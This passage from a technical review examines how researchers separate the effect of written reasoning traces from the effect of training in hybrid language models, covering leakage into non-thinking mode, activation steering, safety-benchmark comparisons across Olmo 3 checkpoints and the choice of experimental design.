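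Zhu and colleagues chose the layers and the number of dimensions before seeing any AIME results, and they didn't search for the subspace with the largest effect. This makes such an illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. The exchange also made responses shorter and less reflective in one direction and longer and more reflective in the other, as expected if it moved the model between its two modes.

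A further experiment traced part of the change to single attention heads. It replaced the output of one head at a time in the original Qwen3-8B with the trained model's output for that head. One head in layer 18, which is among those that attend most to the empty think block, produced 44% of the trained model's movement along the think direction. In the two smaller models, the top heads produced 37% and 54%. These effects can't be added across heads, and they are effects on activations, not accuracy. They suggest that training weakened the signal that normally keeps the model from thinking.

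### Why the reward favours thinking-like answers

A reward for correct answers can indirectly encourage thinking if correct responses tend to look more like thinking. Zhu and colleagues checked for this pattern by having the original Qwen3-8B answer each of 256 training questions 20 times in non-thinking mode.

GRPO compares responses in groups, here of five. A right answer earns a reward of $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$, and each response's weight in training, called its advantage, is

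$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If one answer in five is right, the mean is $-0.6$ and the standard deviation is 0.894. The right answer gets an advantage of $1.6/0.894 = 1.79$, and each wrong one gets $-0.45$. If four are right, each gets only 0.45. Groups in which all five are right or all are wrong have no effect.

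Right answers had higher think win rates than wrong answers in groups with the same number right:

| Right answers in the group | Win rate, right answers | Win rate, wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 51.9% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 54.3% | 52.2% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 45.2% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 40.5% | 38.0% | 2.5 |

The decline down each column mostly reflects difficulty, since harder questions get more thinking-like responses and fewer correct ones. The last column matters more because training contrasts responses to the same question, so differences between questions cancel within a group. This leaves a small but consistent bias towards thinking-like answers.

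The team computed one training step from these responses to test whether such a small lean could move the weights. The step moved the model 0.0075 of the way along the think direction. Shuffling the advantages within each group gave $-0.0022$, and reinforcing every response equally gave 0.0006. The movement therefore depends on which responses were right, not just on training the model on its own text. This was only one step, but a full training run repeats such steps many times with the same kind of reward.

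Reasoning at length helps models answer correctly, and the quickest way for a hybrid model to get more answers right may be to use the reasoning behaviour it already has. Leakage therefore doesn't mean that the reward is flawed.

### Why one direction explains less in the second study

Zhu and colleagues also exchanged a single dimension, the average difference between the modes. It removed only 22% of the gain. Liu and Honavar removed 42 to 52% from models trained with the same method, also using a single direction. The two interventions are less alike than they sound:

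| | Liu and Honavar | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text used for the direction | Each mode's own responses | The same responses in both modes |
| Layers changed | Layer 20 | The first 35 of 36 |
| Change at each token | Subtracts the same vector | Substitutes the original model's value for that token |

The source of the text probably matters a good deal, since activations partly reflect the words. Liu and Honavar compare the trained model's own responses with the original's, so the shift they subtract includes the effect of the different words. In the exchange, both models read the trained model's words. The exchange therefore keeps the effect those words have on both models' activations and removes only what the new weights add.

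An experiment in the second study's appendix supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues built a direction from each mode's own text, as Liu and Honavar had, and added it to the original Qwen3-8B at layer 18 alone. Accuracy rose from 19% to 60%, well past the 43% that training had achieved. An own-text direction is evidently a powerful lever even at one layer, so the larger number of layers in the exchange didn't make it the stronger intervention. (This experiment used one response per problem, and the push was the full gap between the modes, about twice the distance that training had moved the model on the same-text measure.)

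Substituting a value also has a different effect from subtracting a constant. The difference between the modes varies from token to token, so a single average can't fully capture it. That may be why going from one dimension to eight raised the share removed from 22% to 75%.

Chance could also account for some of the gap. The 22% is 9 answers out of 40, and with 180 responses per condition, noise could move it by 20 percentage points in either direction. Nobody has yet changed the text, the layers and the type of intervention one at a time. Using a same-text direction in Liu and Honavar's procedure would be a good start.

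### What the remainder can mean

After steering Qwen3-8B back, 17.1 of the 29.4 points gained through reinforcement learning remained. In the other study, a quarter of the gain remained after the subspace exchange. These remainders could include several things other than true improvement in non-thinking mode.

Some of the remaining gain may be leakage that the intervention missed. Liu and Honavar also subtracted the trained model's entire average shift at layer 20. This lowered accuracy to 32.5%, compared with 34.9% when they subtracted only the part along the think direction, so half of the gain still survived. But a constant vector at one layer can't undo changes that vary from token to token or arise in later layers. The eight-dimensional exchange affects both kinds of change and left less of the gain, though in a different training run.

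The model may also have learned to use its existing reasoning better. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2% with 9,293 tokens per response, while the original model, steered to a similar length of 10,773 tokens, scored 43.5%. Liu and Honavar cut responses off at 8,192 tokens during training, which rewards a model for reaching the answer sooner. Users would welcome that improvement even if the model could already solve all the same problems in thinking mode.

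Part of the gain from training can also come from fixing faults such as repetition. MiniCPM got stuck repeating itself in 31.7% of its non-thinking responses before training and 1.6% after. Its answers also became shorter on average, while its accuracy more than doubled. Steering the original model towards thinking mode also stopped the repetition, so this improvement may or may not come from reusing thinking behaviour.

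Solving problems that a model failed before training doesn't prove that it has gained a new ability, either. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, trained Qwen3-4B by self-distillation in non-thinking mode, with the frozen copy reading a worked solution to a different problem. In non-thinking mode, the original model had failed 45 of the 90 test problems on all 48 attempts at each. After training, the model solved those 45 problems in about three of 48 attempts on average. This would show a new ability only if the original model also couldn't solve them in thinking mode.

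The experiments show that a large share of the gain depends on activations that resemble thinking mode. The gain that remains after steering can't show that training added nothing, because the part that steering removes may include skills that the model uses only when it reasons at length. A leakage ratio of 79% also doesn't limit what a better method could teach.

### A baseline that moves

All of this makes non-thinking mode a poor fixed point for measuring a training effect. The switch and the prompt stay the same after training, but the behaviour they select has changed. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* shows how much this can matter, because it gives scores in both modes for several ways of training Qwen3-8B. The figures are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and the last column is the difference between the modes:

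| Further training | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 63.1 | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode | 23.7 | 64.3 | 40.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.0 | 63.0 | 13.0 |
| Self-distillation, copy in non-thinking mode | 20.4 | 64.5 | 44.1 |
| Self-distillation, copy in thinking mode | 44.6 | 65.3 | 20.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning has a training effect of 30.7 points with thinking off and of −0.1 points with thinking on. Someone who tested only the first would report a large advance in mathematics, and someone who tested only the second would report none. The thinking effect shrinks from 43.8 to 13.0 points although the thinking score hardly changes. Reasoning at answer time hasn't become less useful to this model. More of it now happens with the switch off. (The paper picked the best checkpoint separately for each mode, so the differences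 are not strict fixed-weight comparisons.)

In the two self-distillation rows, the copy saw no reference solution. Just putting it in thinking mode raised the non-thinking score by 24 points, and the responses grew several times longer.

The gain doesn't always require a copy in thinking mode, though. Ichihara and colleagues kept both the model and the copy in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's average on the same three competitions rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the copy was given the solution, and to 41.4% when it was given a solution to another problem. The earlier paper found almost no non-thinking gain with a non-thinking copy, whichever solution the copy was given, and it isn't clear why the results differ. The rise to 41.4% may still involve leakage, since that model's responses also became longer, and reinforcement learning produces leakage without any copy.

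Thinking mode is the more stable baseline in these experiments, but it can change too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared ways of training a hybrid model on human preferences. Training on examples split evenly between the two modes gave better results in thinking mode, including on mathematics and programming, than training in thinking mode alone. Training in one mode can therefore improve the other for reasons unrelated to leakage.

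A claim that training has improved non-thinking mode needs scores and response lengths from both modes, before and after training. The most demanding comparison is with the original model's thinking mode at the same number of tokens, which Liu and Honavar recommend for work that aims to raise a model's best performance. If the trained model scores higher in that comparison, it reasons more efficiently than before. To show that it can solve more problems, it would also have to beat the original model when that model has enough tokens to finish its reasoning traces.

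## What comparisons of separately trained models can and cannot show

Finding out what training did to a model requires comparing at least two checkpoints, so running one checkpoint in two modes can't show it. But two released models rarely differ in only one respect.

### What changes besides the trace

A chat model and a reasoning model may have had different pretraining, post-training examples, rewards and training stages. The reasoning model also writes a trace. Suppose the two models differ in four factors, namely pretraining, post-training data, training objective and mode. With two settings for each factor, there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and the two released models provide scores for only two of them. A researcher could turn one model into the other by changing the factors one at a time in any of $4! = 24$ orders, and each order could attribute different shares of the score gap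 to the four factors. If only the weights and the mode differed, there would be two orders.

Separately trained models can also score differently because they were tested differently. In their safety tests of the Olmo 3 family, Latif and colleagues allowed the Instruct models 1,024 tokens per response and the Think models 12,000. They gave the pretrained model its requests as raw text but used chat templates for the later checkpoints.

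The result can also depend on which chat model the reasoning model is compared with. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, gave unsafe final answers to 18.3% of the AILuminate requests that it answered. The rate was 15.5% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 21.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Reasoning therefore appears to reduce safety when the comparison is with Qwen and to improve it when the comparison is with Llama, a model of the same size. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the rate was 54.5% for VibeThinker-1.5B and 10.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but neither this difference nor those between the larger models measures the effect of reasoning alone.

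### One model's two modes beside two different models

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used both designs. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and they compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its chat model V3. The tasks were puzzles that the researchers could make harder by adding pieces, such as disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

On easy puzzles, the non-thinking side did as well as the thinking side or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking side did better. On the hardest puzzles, both sides scored zero, although the thinking side reached zero at a slightly higher difficulty.

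The paper treats each pair as a thinking model and a non-thinking model, but the two pairs support different conclusions. Claude's weights were the same in both modes, so any difference comes from thinking. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, but the gap between them combines the effects of thinking and later training. For example, R1 might do worse on easy puzzles because it thinks too long, or because its training weakened something that V3 kept. Running R1 with an empty think block would have helped separate these explanations.

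Apple's page on *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the comparison as "under equivalent inference compute". Matching compute makes a comparison of thinking and non-thinking answers fairer, but R1 and V3 still have different weights.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the scoring failed to distinguish limits on reasoning from limits on output length, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The first objection is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi, where $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Fifteen disks take at least 32,767 moves, or more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens per move. Output limits could therefore explain the collapse at the highest difficulty, but they don't explain the results on easy puzzles, whose solutions are short.

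### Two branches from one pretrained model

The Olmo 3 family removes the difference in pretraining. Its developers trained an Instruct branch and a Think branch from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and released a checkpoint after each stage. Latif and colleagues measured the percentage of unsafe final answers at every stage:

| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
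|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model (shared) | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Preference tuning | 5.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (final) | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

The final Think model was 3.7 points less safe on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points less safe on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Noise between runs is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the fine-tuned Instruct model's rates differed by 0.9 and 0.6 points between two runs with the same settings.

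The gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning, at 5.9 and 9.0 points, and it shrank on both benchmarks during reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the explanation that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems wore away the Think model's safety training. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the more promising place to look for a cause, but at that stage the branches' data differed in more than whether the examples contained traces. Latif and colleagues warn that the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

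Results from five more checkpoints suggest that training data and objectives can have a large effect. The Olmo team also trained a series of RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, with rewards from different kinds of task. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% on a mixture, 25.7% on programming, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general tasks. Although these models share a starting point and a broad method, their unsafe rates span 45 points, about 12 times the final gap between Instruct and Think. Data may matter less in the main branches, because the RL-Zero models had no safety fine-tuning. Even so, a difference of a few points between branches trained on different data could easily come from the data.

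The gap also includes any effect of thinking, because the Think models wrote traces and the Instruct models didn't. In the same team's fixed-weight tests of Qwen3, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.2 points. Both Olmo gaps fall within that range, so thinking could account for all of the difference or very little of it. Testing the Think checkpoints on the same requests with an empty think block would help show how much.

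### Scoring every stage in both modes

A full design scores each checkpoint with thinking on and off, so any two checkpoints give all four combinations of weights and mode. Kou and colleagues came close to this design when they looked for the training stage at which models start to read "some" literally.

To test the models without thinking, they gave each checkpoint a fixed prompt with four worked examples and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. These are the percentages of pragmatic readings, in which "some" implies "not all":

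| Family | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 75.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 32.1 |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | Not given | 46.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces nearly halved Olmo 3's pragmatic readings, even though the model wrote no trace in this test. Someone who compared only the pretrained model's direct answers with the final model's answers after thinking would have counted this drop as part of the effect of thinking. Preference tuning then reversed some of the drop, and 1,375 steps of reinforcement learning brought the figure to its lowest point.

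For two Olmo 3 stages, the paper also gives the thinking effect on "some", measured against a forced empty think block. It was −32.1 points after preference tuning and −2.6 after the final reinforcement learning. (A table in the appendix gives the final effect as +2.6. With a standard deviation of 8 points between random seeds, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.)

Let $w_0$ be the preference-tuned checkpoint and $w_1$ the final one. Using −2.6, the interaction is

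$$I = T(w_1) - T(w_0) = -2.6 - (-32.1) = 29.5$$

The direct answers give a training effect without thinking of $R(0) = 32.1 - 53.8 = -21.7$. With thinking, the training effect is then $R(1) = R(0) + I = 7.8$. The gap between the earlier model's direct answers and the final model's answers after thinking therefore splits in two ways:

$$-24.3 = \underbrace{-21.7}_{\text{training first}} + \underbrace{(-2.6)}_{\text{then thinking}} = \underbrace{-32.1}_{\text{thinking first}} + \underbrace{7.8}_{\text{then training}}$$

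Training accounts for almost the whole shift in one order, while thinking accounts for more than the whole shift in the other. This split is only an illustration, because the direct answers used a four-example prompt and the thinking effects were measured with a different prompt. The interaction doesn't have that problem, since both thinking effects came from the same kind of test.

Kou and colleagues observe that the thinking effect shrank as the direct answers became more literal. That makes sense if thinking and training both make answers more literal, because less remains for thinking to change. But about a third of the final model's direct answers were still pragmatic, so thinking could have lowered that share further. Testing both modes with the same prompt would show whether thinking had stopped making the model's answers more literal.

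### Families that don't follow the same path

Tülu 3, an openly documented family of chat models built on Llama 3.1, has no thinking mode. Its largest recorded drop came during preference tuning, and reinforcement learning did not change the figure. A literal reading of "some" therefore does not reliably show that a model has learned to write long traces.

Imitating reasoning traces doesn't always make direct answers more literal. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on R1's outputs, and its direct answers were pragmatic in 85.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Olmo 3 showed the opposite pattern. However, DeepSeek's model card lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the distilled model's starting point, rather than Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the difference could come from Qwen's extra training on mathematics.

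Kou and colleagues predicted before the main runs that reinforcement learning with checkable answers would produce the literal reading, but only Olmo 2 had its largest drop in pragmatic readings at that stage. In the RL-Zero series, training the pretrained Olmo 3 on mathematics left its pragmatic readings at 78.2%, and training on a mixture of tasks raised them to 94.9%. The team calls its evidence on training stages correlational. The core sets are also so small that a 36-point drop may involve only nine or ten items.

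Differences in training can confound comparisons of thinking effects even across sizes of one model family. On the larger held-out set, thinking changed the pragmatic reading of "some" by −49.8 points in Qwen3-4B, −37.7 in Qwen3-8B, −22.6 in Qwen3-14B and −55.6 in Qwen3-32B. The effect shrinks from 4B to 14B, then more than doubles at 32B. Qwen3-32B is the largest of the four, but it is also the only flagship, so its training differed too.

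To get a clearer answer, Kou and colleagues examined two model families, each trained with the same recipe at two sizes. In Olmo 3 Think, the effect on the core items was near zero at 7B and −11.5 points at 32B. In gpt-oss, where they compared high with low reasoning effort, it was −30.8 points at 20B and −6.4 at 120B, the latter not statistically significant. The effect was stronger in the larger Olmo model but in the smaller gpt-oss model, so size alone doesn't predict the result.

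### Rebuilding a thinking model from its base

Comparing scores from several checkpoints can show when in training a model changed, but not what kind of change occurred. To study the kind of change, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues compared nine pretrained models with thinking models derived from them in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They steered each pretrained model to see how close its accuracy could get to the thinking model's. If steering closes most of the gap, the pretrained model probably already had the necessary reasoning skills.

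The procedure has three steps:

1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** The thinking model solves problems, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence. A small sparse autoencoder then groups the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step.
2. **Learn a vector for each category.** The pretrained model reads the thinking model's text. At points where the two models predict different next tokens, training adjusts the category's vector so that adding it makes the pretrained model more likely to choose the thinking model's token. A small network sets the strength.
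3. **Write with both models.** The pretrained model writes while the thinking model reads the same text. Where their predictions differ, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the software adds that category's vector to the pretrained model.

The paper calls the result a hybrid model, but it isn't a hybrid reasoning model with two modes. If $A_{\text{base}}$, $A_{\text{steered}}$ and $A_{\text{thinking}}$ are the accuracies of the pretrained, steered and thinking models, the share of the gap recovered is

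$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{steered}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{thinking}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

On three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. For four models distilled from R1, the paper gives a figure of 11%. (That matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500. Including the third test lowers it to about 8.5%.)

Three of the thinking models started from Qwen2.5-32B, which allows a closer comparison:

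| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K recovery | MATH500 recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1's outputs | 31.8% | 14.8% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 23–29% |

For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on GSM8K, steering raised accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, just below the thinking model's 97.2%. The two other thinking models reached similar accuracy, so their scores can't explain why steering closed less of the gap for them. This difference in recovery is the main evidence Venhoff and colleagues give for their view that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps, while imitation changes the steps themselves.

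The controls support the idea that the vectors carry useful information. In the two reinforcement-learning pairs examined, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing a random category at each point cut this to 20–28%, and random vectors made the pretrained model worse than it was without steering.

The thinking model still helps a lot, because it reads every token and marks where it would have written something else. When the researchers steered at random places instead, recovery fell to 28% in the 32B model and below zero in the 1.5B one. The result shows that the pretrained model can carry out many of the steps when the thinking model chooses where to steer, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model could reason as well on its own.

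The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Distillation may have taught them new reasoning steps, or the method may have failed to find the right vectors, as the paper acknowledges. Recovery rose with the size of the distilled models, from nothing in the smaller ones to roughly 20% in the largest. The contrast between training methods is also a cross-model comparison. All four models trained only by reinforcement learning come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, and all four distilled models were distilled from R1, so a different reward or teacher could give a different result.

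Recovery also doesn't measure the thinking effect, because the gap used to calculate recovery combines changes in the weights with changes in how much the models wrote. The pretrained model already wrote out solutions, and nobody ran the thinking models without their traces.

### What thinking models write more often

Some studies compare models' reasoning instead of their accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were thinking models and seven were instruct models, matched in pairs where possible. GPT-4o recorded whether each response contained any of nine behaviours.

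For each behaviour $b$, the team calculated how much more often responses were correct when it was present, a difference they call Lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

The frequencies below are ranges over the six benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives MATH-500 alone. Lift is in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Thinking models | Instruct models | Lift, text models | Lift, image models |
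|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

The behaviours that are much more common in thinking models only weakly predict whether an answer is right. Problem difficulty could explain part of this, since a model probably expresses more doubt on hard problems. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore had thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared responses to the same problem. The thinking model was about as accurate when it expressed uncertainty as when it did not. Accuracy was higher in responses that corrected an earlier step, by 27 points for the thinking model and 8 points for the instruct model.

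The very high Lift for well-judged confidence needs more caution. Text models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o marked it as present and 20.0% when it didn't. GPT-4o saw the correct answer when judging, so it could easily have marked confidence as misplaced just because the answer was wrong. It rarely gave the well-judged label to correct answers with poor reasoning, which suggests the label also reflects something about the reasoning. A judge that didn't know the correct answer would give a better test.

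The paper attributes the difference in frequencies to reasoning-oriented training, but the thinking models also wrote traces. Turning thinking on made Qwen3-8B use far more reflective words with no change in its weights. Each behaviour is also more likely to appear at least once in a longer text. The study shows how often these behaviours appear in the output of thinking models, but finding out how much of the difference comes from the weights would require running those models without a trace.

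### Choosing a design for the question

To isolate the effect of training on traces, researchers would need two training runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in whether the examples contain traces. Because training is partly random, they would also need to repeat each run, and they would need to score the resulting models in both modes. Wang and colleagues came close to this design with their fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, but some of the apparent training effect may have come from visible reasoning in the answers.

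Many questions need less than this:

| Research question | Suitable design | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Should a user turn thinking on? | One checkpoint with its own switch, tested on the user's tasks | Whether other models would benefit |
| How much does written reasoning help this model? | One checkpoint with thinking on, thinking off and an answer-only condition | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
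| Is a trace a better use of tokens than several direct answers? | Both modes at equal token use | Which is better at other budgets |
| When does the answer change during thinking? | Forced answers at successive points in the same trace | Whether forcing an answer changes it |
| Which released model works better? | Both models with their recommended settings | Why one works better |
| At which training stage did behaviour change? | Successive checkpoints in both modes, with the same prompts | Which part of that stage caused the change |
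| Does training on traces cause the change? | Repeated training runs that differ only in the traces, scored in both modes | Whether the result holds for other models and data |
| Did training add new reasoning steps or better timing? | Reconstruction from the pretrained model, with controls | Whether low recovery is a failure of the method |
| Did training in non-thinking mode reuse thinking behaviour? | Both modes before and after training, plus changes to the activations | How much of the remaining gain is a new ability |
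| What do thinking models write more often? | Labelled responses from many matched pairs | Whether training or the trace is responsible, and whether the behaviour helps |
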